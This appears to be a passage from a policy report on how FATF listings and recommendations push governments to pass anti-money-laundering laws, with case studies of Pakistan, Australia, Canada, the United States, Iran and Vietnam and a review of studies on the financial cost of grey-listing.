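The FATF reaches banks in London or Mumbai through Recommendation 19, on higher-risk countries. Under it, every country should require its financial institutions to apply enhanced due diligence to people and firms from countries "for which this is called for by the FATF". Every country should also be able to impose countermeasures, either when the FATF asks or on its own initiative. Examples in the interpretive note include refusing to let banks from the listed country open branches, forbidding domestic banks to open branches there, and ordering domestic banks to review or close correspondent accounts. Banks hold these accounts at foreign banks to make payments abroad, and a bank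 without any is largely cut off from international business.

If the FATF blacklists a country that has no statute on customer checks, other countries' laws require their banks to examine its citizens and companies more closely. Exporters in the listed country may wait longer for payments or find that a foreign bank will not open an account for them, and they can complain to their government.

The legal effect of a FATF listing varies by country. In the United States, the Patriot Act of 2001 requires extra checks on correspondent accounts held for banks licensed in a country that an intergovernmental group has designated as non-cooperative, if the US belongs to the group and agrees with the designation. Grey-listing alone creates no such blanket requirement (National Law Review, 2026), and American banks' duties come from domestic law. FinCEN (2026) tells banks that they "should consider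 the FATF's stance" when they review their policies.

The FATF does not call for enhanced due diligence against grey-listed countries, but European law went further. The European Commission keeps a list of high-risk countries that includes most grey-listed ones, and EU banks must apply enhanced due diligence to customers there. In January 2024 the United Kingdom wrote both FATF lists, as updated, into its Money Laundering Regulations, so a decision by the Plenary in Paris could change when British banks must apply enhanced due diligence without further British legislation. A grey-listed country's companies could therefore face these checks in two of the world's largest financial markets, although the Treasury proposed in 2025 to limit the UK's automatic duty to the black list.

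Regulators elsewhere pass the lists on to firms. In *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026), New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs told businesses it was important to keep up to date with the lists. Business Standard's *FATF takes four countries off grey list, retains Myanmar on high-risk list* (2026) reports that India's central bank circulated the October changes with a reminder that they do not prevent legitimate trade.

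The FATF is slow to carry out its threats. In May, a notice from Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026) relayed the FATF's warning that it would consider countermeasures against Myanmar if it saw no further progress by June. In October Myanmar was still not subject to countermeasures, and the FATF had moved the deadline to February 2027. Vietnam, which is on the grey list, has received a warning with the same deadline. How much money listed countries lose is disputed, but a government facing a listing has to decide whether to legislate before it knows how much its own country would lose.

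### Which duties were binding already

The rules on freezing assets are the strongest example of FATF standards that restate binding law. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states must carry out the Security Council's decisions. In resolution 1267 of 1999, the Council ordered states to freeze the funds of the Taliban, and it later extended the measures to al-Qaida and Islamic State. The Council's committees list the people and groups whose assets states must freeze.

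Resolution 1373 has no central list. It requires each state to freeze terrorists' assets, make the financing of terrorism a crime, and stop anyone in its territory from making funds available to terrorists. Recommendation 6 sets out how countries should implement both resolutions. A government that lets a bank keep serving a person on the 1267 list therefore risks a bad FATF rating and also breaches the UN Charter.

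Treaties are another reason governments legislate. Under Recommendation 36, countries should join and implement the UN conventions on drug trafficking (1988), terrorist financing (1999), organised crime (2000) and corruption (2003). A state that follows this non-binding Recommendation therefore takes on binding treaty obligations. Nearly every state is now a party to all four conventions.

Some of these obligations concern private firms. Article 18 of the terrorist-financing convention requires parties to make financial institutions identify their customers by the most efficient measures available and report transactions suspected of stemming from crime. Article 14 of the corruption convention requires parties to supervise banks under a system that emphasises customer identification, record-keeping and the reporting of suspicious transactions. Know-your-customer duties therefore have some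 basis in binding international law.

But the treaties leave most of the content open. Article 14 sets no threshold for one-off transactions and does not list the information a bank must collect. It mentions identifying the beneficial owner only "where appropriate". A state could satisfy the article with a much thinner statute than Recommendation 10 calls for.

| Duty on the firm | Binding obligation on the state | What rests mainly on the Recommendations |
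|---|---|---|
| Freeze a listed terrorist's assets and refuse to provide funds | Resolutions 1267 and 1373 | How supervisors check firms, and how the FATF grades the result |
| Report suspicious transactions | The terrorist-financing convention, with more general terms in those on corruption and organised crime | Reports of attempted transactions, and the ban on warning the customer |
| Identify customers | The same three conventions, in broad terms | Thresholds, checks on the owners behind companies, continuous monitoring, refusal of customers who cannot be identified |
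| Send names with a payment | The corruption convention, under which states need only consider such a rule | The travel rule for banks and crypto firms |
| Apply customer checks outside finance | General wording on other professions and businesses at risk | The specific duties of estate agents, jewellers, lawyers and accountants |

Even the binding rules in the middle column reach a bank only through national law.

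The binding rules also depend on the FATF for much of their day-to-day enforcement. FATF assessors examine the laws of states that freeze assets too slowly, which the Security Council rarely does. Recommendation 6, which covers these freezes, is one of the six Recommendations that count most in FATF assessments.

### Pakistan, 2018 to 2022

The FATF put Pakistan back on the grey list in June 2018, after the United States and several European governments pressed for it. Pakistan had last been on the list until February 2015. The new action plan had 27 items, nearly all on terrorist financing. Among other things, the FATF wanted Pakistan to apply asset freezes under resolutions 1267 and 1373, backed by "a comprehensive legal obligation", and to prosecute people who raised money for listed groups. By February 2020, after every deadline in the plan had passed, Pakistan had largely completed 14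 of the 27 items.

Meanwhile, the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG), the regional body to which Pakistan belongs, published a separate mutual evaluation of the country in October 2019. It rated Pakistan compliant with one Recommendation, largely compliant with nine, partially compliant with 26 and non-compliant with four. It rated effectiveness low on ten of the eleven outcomes. The evaluation started an observation period of about a year.

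So by mid-2020 the government had to finish an overdue action plan on terrorist financing and fix its general anti-money-laundering law. Parliament passed most of the necessary statutes between late July and mid-September, before the FATF's October Plenary. According to Pakistani press reports, about fifteen laws were amended for this purpose. The main ones correspond to the two sets of demands as follows.

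| What the FATF or the APG had found missing | Statute passed in 2020 | New duties for firms and other private bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Action plan: a full legal basis for UN asset freezes, and penalties for breaches | United Nations (Security Council) (Amendment) Act and Anti-Terrorism (Amendment) Act | Heavier penalties for those who fund or deal with listed persons |
| Action plan: wider investigation of terrorist financing | Anti-Terrorism (Third Amendment) Act | No general new duty; investigators gained powers of surveillance and undercover work |
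| APG evaluation: customer checks and supervision outside finance | Anti-Money Laundering (Second Amendment) Act | Estate agents, jewellers, lawyers, accountants and company-formation agents must identify customers, keep records and report suspicions in specified situations |
| APG evaluation: hidden ownership of companies | Companies (Amendment) Act and Limited Liability Partnership (Amendment) Act | Companies and partnerships must record who ultimately owns them; companies may not issue bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate |
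| APG evaluation: oversight of religious and charitable endowments | Islamabad Capital Territory Waqf Properties Act | Managers of endowments in the capital must register them and account for their money |
| APG evaluation: cooperation with foreign investigators | Mutual Legal Assistance (Criminal Matters) Act | No general new duty; the government gained a procedure for handling foreign requests |

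The Anti-Money Laundering (Second Amendment) Act mattered most for businesses, such as estate agents, that had faced little or no supervision. Banks noticed less change because the State Bank of Pakistan already required them to check their customers. The Act named an authority to regulate each group and gave it power to impose penalties. The Federal Board of Revenue, the tax authority, became responsible for estate agents and jewellers and issued detailed regulations before the end of September. A Pakistani regulator could now fine an estate agent in Lahore under domestic law for failing to identify a buyer.

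The two largest opposition parties, the Pakistan Muslim League (N) and the Pakistan Peoples Party, had helped pass the bills on UN sanctions and terrorism in July, but they resisted the anti-money-laundering bill, which gave investigators wider powers of arrest. Several of their leaders were already facing corruption cases, and the parties argued that the government would use these powers against its opponents. Prime Minister Imran Khan's government replied that they were using the FATF bills as leverage to weaken the country's anti-corruption law.

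On 25 August the Senate, where the opposition had a majority, rejected the anti-money-laundering and endowments bills. It later rejected the third anti-terrorism bill. The government took all three to a joint sitting of both houses on 16 September, where it could outvote the opposition. Pakistani newspapers reported a count of 200 to 190 on one of the motions. Opposition members walked out, complaining that the speaker had not let their leaders speak. Jamiat Ulema-e-Islam (F), a religious party, and many clerics objected to the endowments law, which they saw as state interference with mosques and religious schools at the demand of foreigners.

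The timing is good evidence that the FATF's pressure caused this legislation. The FATF had called for duties on estate agents, jewellers and lawyers since 2003, and Pakistan had done little about it. Parliament then passed the law within a year of the APG's report, even though the government lacked a Senate majority, and ministers openly presented it as necessary to leave the grey list. But Pakistan had also agreed a loan programme of about 6 billion dollars with the International Monetary Fund in 2019, under which it committed to make progress on the FATF's action plan. The loan may therefore explain part of the grey list's effect.

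In October 2020 the FATF credited Pakistan with 21 of the 27 items, including the stronger penalties in the Anti-Terrorism Act, but kept it on the list despite the statutes. In June 2021, with one item still open, the FATF added a second plan of seven items based on the APG's evaluation. One of them required Pakistan to amend the mutual legal assistance act that parliament had passed the year before, and parliament amended it. By then the APG had raised the number of Recommendations on which it rated Pakistan compliant or largely compliant from 10 to 31.

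The last item of the original plan called for investigations and convictions of senior leaders of groups on the UN lists, which parliament could not deliver by passing laws. In June 2022 the FATF accepted that Pakistan had substantially completed all 34 items. It then sent a team to verify this and removed the country from its list on 21 October 2022.

A government still risks FATF scrutiny if it repeals these laws after its country is removed from the list. Under the current procedures, the Plenary can demand a new report if a country seriously weakens its law on any of the six core Recommendations, and any delegation can nominate a backtracking country for active review. Pakistani politicians still take this into account. In December 2024 President Asif Ali Zardari sent back a bill on the registration of religious schools, and the Pakistani press reported that his objections included possible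 criticism from the FATF. He signed the bill later that month.

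## Does the grey list work through lost money or through fear of losing it?

The FATF's grey list carries no penalty of its own. Any financial cost comes from banks and investors abroad, who may respond to a listing by lending less, charging more or closing accounts. The financial and legal effects of a listing need separate evidence, though writers on the FATF often treat the financial cost as the reason governments legislate. A country could lose money without changing its laws, or change its laws to avoid a loss that would never have come.

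### Banks as enforcers

The political scientist Julia Morse developed the leading theory of why the lists work. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argued that international banks impose the punishment that the FATF cannot. They use the list as information about risk and move resources away from listed countries. She later called this "unofficial market enforcement".

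Suppose a bank in a newly listed country makes its euro payments through an account at a bank in Frankfurt. The Frankfurt bank may now have to carry out extra checks, and may decide that the account is not worth keeping. The local bank can improve its own records, but only parliament can make terrorist financing a crime, so the bank can only lobby for the law. Morse, in *The Bankers' Blacklist*, describes banks in listed countries as strong advocates of new laws for this reason. Parliament then legislates under pressure from the country's own banks as well as from foreign officials.

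The theory applies only if banks regard the organisation that publishes the list as a credible judge of government policy and the listed countries are competing for international money. A country that sanctions have already cut off from foreign banks has little of that money left to lose.

Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. This is evidence that the list affects legislation, but it concerns only one offence, and a law may produce no convictions. The result also does not show that banks caused the change. The country's action plan may require the law, and lenders may press for it too, as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) did in Pakistan. Any of these pressures could produce the same result, so supporting Morse's theory also requires evidence that money left.

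She looked for it in quarterly figures on cross-border bank liabilities, the sums outstanding between banks in different countries, for 2010 to 2015. Her model compared each country's figures while it was on the list with its figures at other times, allowing for a general trend and for conditions such as inflation, growth and public debt. Liabilities were about 14% lower during a listing. This was a very large effect, given that the median country's liabilities had fallen by only about 10% during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The estimate also rested on just ten listed countries.

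### The ten countries behind the 14%

Case-Ruchala and Nance re-ran Morse's lending model in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (2020). The results below come from a longer version they published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024.

Their main objection is that the large estimated fall depended on which countries had complete data. A standard regression drops any quarter for which a country lacks even one of the control variables, and poor countries often lack several. Morse's data began with 47 listed countries and 3,288 observations, each covering one country in one quarter, but only ten listed countries and 656 observations remained. When Case-Ruchala and Nance kept this small sample and removed the controls, the estimated fall stayed at about 14%, so the controls were not producing it. When they restored the missing countries, still without controls, the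 fall shrank to between 2% and 3% and was no longer statistically significant.

They then extended the data, with listings from 2010 to 2020 and financial figures from 2000. They also changed the method. The usual regression can end up comparing newly listed countries with countries already on the list, which gives misleading answers if the effect of listing changes over time. Case-Ruchala and Nance compared each batch of newly listed countries with countries that the FATF had never listed. They found no significant effect on any of four kinds of flow:

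- cross-border bank liabilities;
- portfolio investment, meaning purchases of shares and bonds;
- foreign direct investment, in which investors build or take control of businesses;
- World Bank development assistance.

These results are too imprecise to show that the effect is zero. For quarterly bank liabilities, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, and Morse's estimate of a 14% fall is well within that range. The simpler regression on the full sample is more precise and would rule out a fall of more than about 7%, but it uses the older method that the two authors criticise. They are also cautious about drawing causal conclusions, because some batches contain very few countries. Their work is a good reason to distrust the 14% figure, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss.

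### Two studies that find a loss

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), contains the estimate that officials are most likely to have heard. It covers 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. Because of missing data, the main regression includes only 81 of them, 28 of which the FATF had grey-listed.

Investment in a country depends on so many things, from American interest rates to the country's own credit rating, that a researcher could pick the controls that give a convenient answer. Kida and Paetzold instead chose their controls with lasso, a machine-learning technique that drops variables that add little to a prediction. They started with 2,842 candidates, many of them variations on the same few dozen measures. They ran lasso once to find variables that predicted capital inflows and again to find variables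 that predicted grey-listing, then included every variable selected by either run in an ordinary regression. The second run matters because leaving out a variable closely tied to listing could distort the result, even if that variable were only a modest predictor of inflows.

They estimated that inflows were lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 10.5%) from three quarters before a listing was announced to three quarters after. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows such as loans each fell by roughly 3% to 3.6% of quarterly GDP. With a window of one quarter on each side of the announcement, the estimated fall in total inflows is 4.8%.

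An effect that large is hard to believe of a warning that forbids no transactions. According to Kida and Paetzold, only about a quarter of emerging and developing countries had a worse quarterly decline during the global financial crisis. Grey-listing accounted for 0.7% of their observations, so a few countries in trouble for other reasons could strongly affect the estimate. To address this, they added artificial observations that resembled the real listings. The estimate remained between 6.3% and 7.5%, but the added observations contain no new information about what happens when the FATF lists a country.

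*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, found a much smaller loss. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP around a listing, depending on the method. The data run from 2000 to 2024 and cover 86 countries, 45 of which the FATF had grey-listed. The paper also uses records of interbank payment messages for 2010 to 2017 and figures on foreign-exchange transactions.

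They used lasso and then a more flexible machine-learning method, which put the fall at 1.8% for banking inflows and 2.3% for capital inflows. Capital inflows fell by about 2.5% in emerging and developing economies and about 1.2% in advanced ones. Lagarda and Verastegui convert the average loss to roughly 0.6% of annual GDP. That figure matches a loss lasting one quarter, and a loss that recurred every quarter would be about four times as large.

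Lagarda and Verastegui also tried to isolate the effect of publishing the list. If inflows would otherwise have moved smoothly, a sudden drop when the FATF publishes its list is probably due to the list. Banking inflows dropped by about 1.25% of quarterly GDP at that point, and capital inflows by 1.43%. When countries left the list, inflows recovered only 40% to 70% of the drop. Lagarda and Verastegui think this is because a bank that has closed a correspondent account must pay to set up the relationship again.

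There are reasons to treat these estimates with caution as well:

- The lasso result for banking inflows is insignificant until controls enter the model, and American interest rates are among the controls that strengthen it. This is puzzling. The model is also supposed to remove anything common to all countries in a given quarter, which should leave American interest rates with nothing to explain.
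- Quarterly data are coarse for locating a sudden drop. If the FATF lists a country in late June, the "listing quarter" is nearly over before anyone can react.
- The paper's tables disagree about whether banking outflows rose or fell at listing.

| Study | Listings in the main estimate | Outcome | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | 10 countries, 2010–2015 | Cross-border bank liabilities | Fall of about 14% |
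| Kida and Paetzold | 28 countries, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows | Fall of 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | Countries first listed in 2010–2020 | Bank liabilities, portfolio flows, direct investment, World Bank aid | None statistically significant |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 45 countries, 2000–2024 | Banking and capital inflows | Fall of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP |

### Why the numbers disagree

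Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the studies measure different things. Case-Ruchala and Nance measured the total stock of bank liabilities, and Lagarda and Verastegui measured new money arriving each quarter. Suppose a country's cross-border bank liabilities equal 40% of its annual GDP, or 160% of its quarterly GDP. A shortfall in banking inflows of 1.8% of quarterly GDP would then reduce the stock by only about 1%, which is too small to detect with a method whose margin of error is tens of percentage points.

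The studies also cover different lists. Lagarda and Verastegui's table of grey-listings includes Israel and Russia in 2000, when the FATF ran a separate blacklist of "non-cooperative" countries that could lead to countermeasures. In their longer analysis, Case-Ruchala and Nance left out Iran, North Korea and countries listed before 2010. A listing backed by the threat of countermeasures may well frighten investors more than today's grey list does.

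The comparison groups also differ. Kida and Paetzold compared grey-listed countries mainly with other emerging economies. Case-Ruchala and Nance used a broader group of countries that the FATF had never listed, whose finances might have been moving differently regardless of the listing. They checked for such differences in the period before listing and found no significant ones, but small batches make this check weak too.

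Investors may also react early, since the evaluation report is public well before the FATF decides on a listing. Kida and Paetzold saw money leaving a few quarters before the announcement. Lagarda and Verastegui found that banking inflows fell by 1.55% when they dated the event from the first public announcement, compared with 1.25% when they dated it from the formal listing. A study that compares the months just before and after a listing will therefore understate the total loss, because inflows have already fallen by then. But part of that loss would come from the bad report, and the country would have suffered it even without a listing.

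Finally, the loss may be brief. In Kida and Paetzold's data, inflows fell sharply at listing and then recovered in a V shape. A study covering a few quarters would capture that dip, but the dip could be too diluted to see in an average over a whole listing, which lasted a median of three and a half years in Case-Ruchala and Nance's sample.

### What banks look at

Case-Ruchala and Nance also asked why banks might ignore the lists. They held seven interviews, mostly with people who work in compliance or sell services to compliance departments. One interviewee complained about how many lists banks have to consult from different governments and organisations. Banks also buy detailed information about individual customers from data companies. LexisNexis, for example, advertised a database of more than five million people and companies, updated daily. A bank learns far less about a particular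 customer from a list of countries, and employees of these data companies said that their software gave the FATF's lists no special weight.

The Wolfsberg Group, an association of thirteen global banks, publishes a standard questionnaire for banks that want correspondent accounts. Nine of its 107 questions mention the FATF, but none of them is about countries on the FATF's lists.

Companies that sell customer data have a commercial reason to regard country lists as crude, so their testimony is not neutral. The lists that compete with the FATF's are also partly copied from it, so a compliance officer in Paris who follows the European Commission's list may still be acting on an FATF decision.

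Case-Ruchala and Nance also cite experiments in which Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent suspicious requests to firms around the world. Mentioning the FATF by name had no significant effect on whether firms complied with the rules. But most of the requests were for help setting up anonymous companies, which is a different business from lending across borders.

Lagarda and Verastegui believe that many banks keep country ratings in automated systems and update them when the FATF publishes its lists. A payment that would have gone through automatically may then wait for an employee to review it. They infer this mainly from the timing of the drop in inflows. They also found that countries received payment messages from a narrower range of counterparties after listing. This fits earlier research, summarised by Kida and Paetzold, in which grey-listed countries received 7% to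 10% fewer payments from abroad, with no consistent change in the number they sent.

Grey-listing probably causes a modest fall in incoming money for emerging economies, perhaps 1% to 2% of one quarter's GDP at the time of listing. Confidence in that range should be low because it depends heavily on one working paper. The evidence for a large and lasting loss is poor.

### Legislation without a loss

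Case-Ruchala and Nance accept that the lists change what governments do, and they did not retest Morse's finding on terrorist-financing laws. They argue that belief in a financial penalty is enough to change what governments do, and they call this belief a "rational myth". The term comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who in 1977 described how organisations adopt procedures because they look rational and respectable, without checking whether they work. In the FATF's case, a technical-looking process produces a list, and governments pass laws to avoid the financial harm they expect from it. Other governments see this and conclude that the danger must be real.

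Officials do talk as if they believe the threat. One told Sharman that the prospect of a blacklisting concentrated policymakers' minds like "a gun to the head". Morse's research describes industry groups and policymakers in Thailand and the Philippines who pushed for reform because they feared the lists. In such cases, domestic lobbying can begin before banks abroad withdraw any money. A version of Morse's theory in which countries reform mainly because they fear losing money could still be right even if the average loss turned out to be close to zero.

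The myth theory also predicts that much of the compliance will be ceremonial, because a government that only wants to avoid a listing has little interest in enforcing the law after it passes. Many jurisdictions have a travel rule for crypto firms but have never enforced it, which would fit this prediction, although it may also be because the laws are new.

"Myth" may be too strong a word, because a government can act out of ordinary caution about an uncertain danger without believing anything false. A finance minister in 2021 could read an IMF paper that put the loss at 7.6% of GDP. Even a minister who doubted that number might reasonably prefer passing a few statutes to running a small risk of losing the country's correspondent accounts.

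Data on listed countries also leave out the threats that worked. The countries that depend most on foreign banks have the strongest reason to fix their laws during the observation period, and if they do, the FATF never lists them. The listed countries will therefore tend to be those whose governments cared less or could not act in time. Their average loss may be small even if a more exposed country would have lost a great deal. Case-Ruchala and Nance argue that their design avoids the usual problems of studying threats, because policymakers anticipate a listing but banks decide where money goes. This doesn't address the selection of countries that end up on the list.

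The evidence that listing causes legislation is therefore stronger than the evidence that it causes financial loss. Morse's statistical result, officials' accounts of their motives and the timing of Pakistan's laws in 2020 all support the link to legislation. It is unclear how much of the effect comes from fear of what banks will do, and how much from the action plan, diplomatic pressure or embarrassment. Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing countries that narrowly met the FATF's numerical thresholds for referral to review with countries that narrowly missed them. The evidence implies that a similar body in another field would need governments to believe in its threat, whether that was lost bank accounts or lost access to chips.

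### Persuasion and shared problem-solving

Mark Nance, who co-wrote the rational-myth paper, had earlier proposed an explanation in which threats matter much less. His *Re-Thinking FATF* (2018) describes the organisation as a case of "experimentalist" governance, in which governments agree on a broad goal, try their own ways of reaching it, examine one another's results and revise the common rules accordingly. On this account, a mutual evaluation is mainly a way to find out what works, and a government changes its law because its officials have come to see a problem and a solution.

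The FATF's early history supports him. Nance's archival research indicates that the founding members considered blacklists and rejected them. They relied on peer review and joint studies of new laundering methods, and did not try to enforce the Recommendations until 2000, eleven years after the FATF began. They then revised the listing process repeatedly, which suggests it was not working as they had hoped. Persuasion also helps explain the behaviour of rich members that have little to fear from a listing. For instance, fear of a bad grade cannot explain the American travel rule for banks, because the rule is older than the FATF's standard.

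Pakistan fits this account less well. Seventeen years of persuasion had not led it to require customer checks by estate agents and jewellers, and parliament acted only under pressure from the grey list and an approaching deadline. Perhaps some Pakistani officials had long agreed with the standard but could not overcome opposition without the deadline, in which case both explanations are partly right.

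Nance's account is strongest for the governments that sit in the Plenary, since they help write the standards and can change them when they prove faulty. Countries without a seat can also learn from an evaluation, especially if their supervisors lack expertise, but the people advising them will also grade them and may recommend them for listing.

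## When do states refuse, delay or misapply the standard?

Pakistan's parliament imposed customer checks on estate agents, lawyers and accountants within a year of a bad evaluation. Australia, one of the FATF's sixteen founding members, took more than twenty years to do the same. Pressure that moves a government with an overdue action plan may have little effect on one that is rich, or on one that sanctions have already cut off from the world's banks. Where the pressure works, governments can still pass laws that nobody enforces, or laws much harsher than the standard.

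### Australia's second tranche

The FATF extended its standard to lawyers, accountants and estate agents in 2003, because launderers use them to buy houses and set up companies. Australia's Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006 covered banks, casinos and bullion dealers, and ministers promised a "second tranche" of duties for the professions. Governments of both main parties then delayed the second tranche. In 2015 the FATF rated Australia non-compliant on the Recommendations covering these professions, but parliament did not pass the duties until 2024.

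Australia's Parliament passed the amendment in November 2024, and the duties began on 1 July 2026. They depend on the service provided, not the job title. A Sydney solicitor who handles a house purchase must identify the client and report suspicions to AUSTRAC, the federal regulator, but one who only argues cases in court has no such duty.

Australia legislated quickly against terrorism after 2001. *Building Legislative Frameworks* (Mokgothu, 2020) cites a count by Christopher Michaelsen and Doron Goldbarsht of more than 55 new federal statutes, many of them urgent. Few of those laws cost ordinary businesses much, but the second tranche would put costs on tens of thousands of firms. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, argued that it would also threaten client confidentiality.

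The threat of grey-listing eventually worked on Australia, but very slowly. Waiting was fairly safe because the FATF's thresholds mostly count how many Recommendations a country fails, so a government can fail the same few for decades without coming near a referral for listing. By 2024 another evaluation was approaching, and ministers cited the risk of grey-listing when they argued for the bill.

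### Canada's lawyers and the constitution

Canada tried to regulate its lawyers much earlier, but its courts stopped it. Regulations under the Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) and Terrorist Financing Act required lawyers to verify the identity of clients for whom they handled money and to keep records of the transactions. Officers of FINTRAC, the federal agency that supervises compliance with the Act, could enter a law office without a warrant and examine its files.

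In February 2015, in *Canada (Attorney General) v. Federation of Law Societies of Canada*, the Supreme Court held that these rules violated the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is part of Canada's constitution. The search powers were unreasonable because officers might read confidential communications between lawyers and clients. A majority held that the record-keeping duties also violated the Charter, because the state may not make lawyers do things that undermine their commitment to the client's cause. A lawyer who must collect information that the authorities can inspect is working partly for the state, possibly against the client.

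The judgment left Canada's parliament free to attempt a narrower law for lawyers, with better safeguards. The FATF's own standard exempts lawyers from reporting privileged information, and lawyers in Britain and the EU have had similar duties for years. In Canada, the profession is still outside the Act.

The FATF adopted its new evaluation of Canada in June 2026, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), and published it on 29 September. *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026), by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, lists the exclusion of lawyers among the weaknesses the assessors found that may be harder to reform. The exclusion seems to have had little effect on Canada's ratings. Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) reports no non-compliant ratings and only four partially compliant ones, on confiscation, company ownership, the supervision of financial institutions and the supervision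 of non-financial businesses. Recommendations 22 and 23, which set out the professions' own duties, are not among the four, so Canada must have been at least largely compliant on them, even though the Act does not cover its lawyers. One possible reason is that the provincial law societies have their own rules on client identification and cash, and the FATF allows professional bodies to supervise lawyers.

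Canada narrowly avoided enhanced follow-up and went into regular follow-up, with three years to complete twelve key actions. The assessors rated six of the eleven outcomes substantial and five moderate. Under the October 2024 thresholds, a sixth moderate outcome or a fifth partially compliant rating would have put the country in enhanced follow-up.

In Canada, the constitution prevailed over the duties on lawyers, and the FATF could respond only with criticism and a lower grade. This is a counterexample to Mokgothu's argument that the FATF treats national law as subordinate to the Recommendations, so that the Recommendations prevail in a conflict.

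### The United States and the owners of companies

People can hide money in a company whose records don't name the real owner. Recommendation 24 calls on countries to make sure that the authorities can find out who that person is. The United States long failed to do this. In *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016), the FATF found "serious gaps in the legal framework" on access to ownership information.

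Congress responded with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021 and required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. FinCEN expected about 32 million existing companies to file. In 2024 the FATF raised the country's rating on Recommendation 24 by two grades, from non-compliant to largely compliant (*United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). The legal news site JD Supra attributes the upgrade partly to the Act and partly to an existing rule that makes banks ask corporate customers who their owners are.

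The United States lifted the reporting duty for almost all companies soon after the upgrade. Companies had challenged the duty in court, and conflicting decisions in late 2024 left them unsure whether they had to file. In March 2025, weeks after President Trump had paused enforcement of the foreign-bribery statute, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. The Treasury did this under its power in the Act to exempt classes of company, without Congress repealing anything.

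A final rule has since made the exemption permanent, according to Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed* (2026). Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to report, and they need not name American owners. FinCEN also plans to delete the data it already holds on people it believes are American. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, warned that the rollback might prolong the risk of illicit finance, as Jarvis reported in *GAO Flags Risks After Corporate Transparency Act Rollback* (2026).

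FATF assessors visited in March 2026, a year after the exemption, and the FATF published their report on 1 December. Its overall verdict is favourable. ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026) gives these results:

- The United States was rated high or substantial on nine of the eleven outcomes.
- It met or largely met 30 of the 40 Recommendations, compared with 32 after the 2024 upgrade. (The FATF had changed its assessment method in between, so the small drop means little by itself.)
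- It entered enhanced follow-up, with three years to fix the main problems.

The commentator Charles Pycraft reports in *FATF US evaluation 2026* that the United States was rated "low" on company ownership. A single low outcome is enough for enhanced follow-up. The assessors criticised the exemption for narrowing the Act. The United States is one of the world's largest centres for forming companies, with more than 5 million formation filings in 2025, according to the Turkish news report *FATF, ABD'yi artırılmış izlemeye aldı; kurumsal şeffaflıkta eksiklikler sürüyor*.

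Lawyers, accountants, estate agents and company-formation agents also remain outside comprehensive American rules, as they were in Australia until 2026. But American enforcement is severe where Congress and the Treasury have chosen to impose duties, as they have on banks. According to ABC Color, TD Bank handled more than 400 million dollars for a laundering network without reporting it in time and paid about 3.1 billion dollars in penalties.

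Enhanced follow-up is separate from the grey list, and the country is far from being listed. It has one of the two lowest grades on only ten Recommendations and at most two outcomes, well short of the usual thresholds for referral.

Listing the United States would also probably do little, because a listing relies on banks being willing to reduce their business with the listed country, and a bank in Frankfurt or Singapore can hardly give up its dollar accounts in New York. The Plenary, which includes the United States, still adopted the report and published the criticism. But a government that regards the exemption as relief for small businesses can accept a poor rating and leave the rule as it is.

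### Iran and Vietnam

Iran, like North Korea, has faced the heaviest pressure the FATF can apply. Iran agreed to an action plan in 2016, the deadlines expired in January 2018 with much of the plan unfinished, and in February 2020 the FATF called for full countermeasures. Two of the missing steps were joining the UN conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing. Parliament had voted for both in 2018, but the Guardian Council objected. The Council is a body of clerics and jurists that can reject legislation, and after its objection the matter stayed with a higher council for years.

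That council approved both conventions in 2025, on conditions that protected Iran's constitution and domestic law. The FATF objected that Iran's reservations to the organised-crime convention, which exclude or change the effect of some provisions for Iran, were too broad. It also wanted Iran to remove an exemption from its terrorist-financing law for groups "attempting to end foreign occupation, colonialism and racism". Iran's government supports Hezbollah and Hamas, and without the exemption, funding them could count as a crime under Iranian law.

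Joining the conventions did not get Iran off the list. In October 2026 the FATF still found fault with Iran's terrorist-financing offence and its system for freezing assets, according to The Tribune. A FinCEN notice that month, relayed in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), mentions four countermeasures that the FATF wants countries to apply to Iran.

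Morse's theory of enforcement by banks predicts that the list will have little force in Iran. American sanctions had already cut the country off from most international banking, so a listing could do little further damage. Compliance would also limit the government's freedom to finance allies and evade sanctions. The pressure still had some effect. Iranian officials who favoured the conventions argued that even banks in friendly countries avoided dealing with Iran because of the FATF. After seven years these officials won conditional approval of the conventions, but not the changes to domestic law that would have imposed the standard on Iranian banks.

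Vietnam has no such sanctions to shield it from the list, but it has still moved slowly. The FATF grey-listed Vietnam in June 2023, and the country's action plan is overdue. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FATF expressed "significant concern" about the pace and said it would consider next steps if Vietnam had not made tangible improvements by February 2027. The FATF has not said what those steps would be, but its listing procedures allow it to move a country to the black list.

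Vietnam's economy grew by about 7% in 2024, its first full calendar year on the grey list, though it might have grown faster without the listing. A government that is still attracting factories and foreign investment has less reason to comply quickly than one that is waiting for an IMF loan, as Pakistan was. If the FATF's threat depends partly on governments expecting a loss, it may weaken when a country spends several years on the list without an obvious loss.

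### Laws on paper

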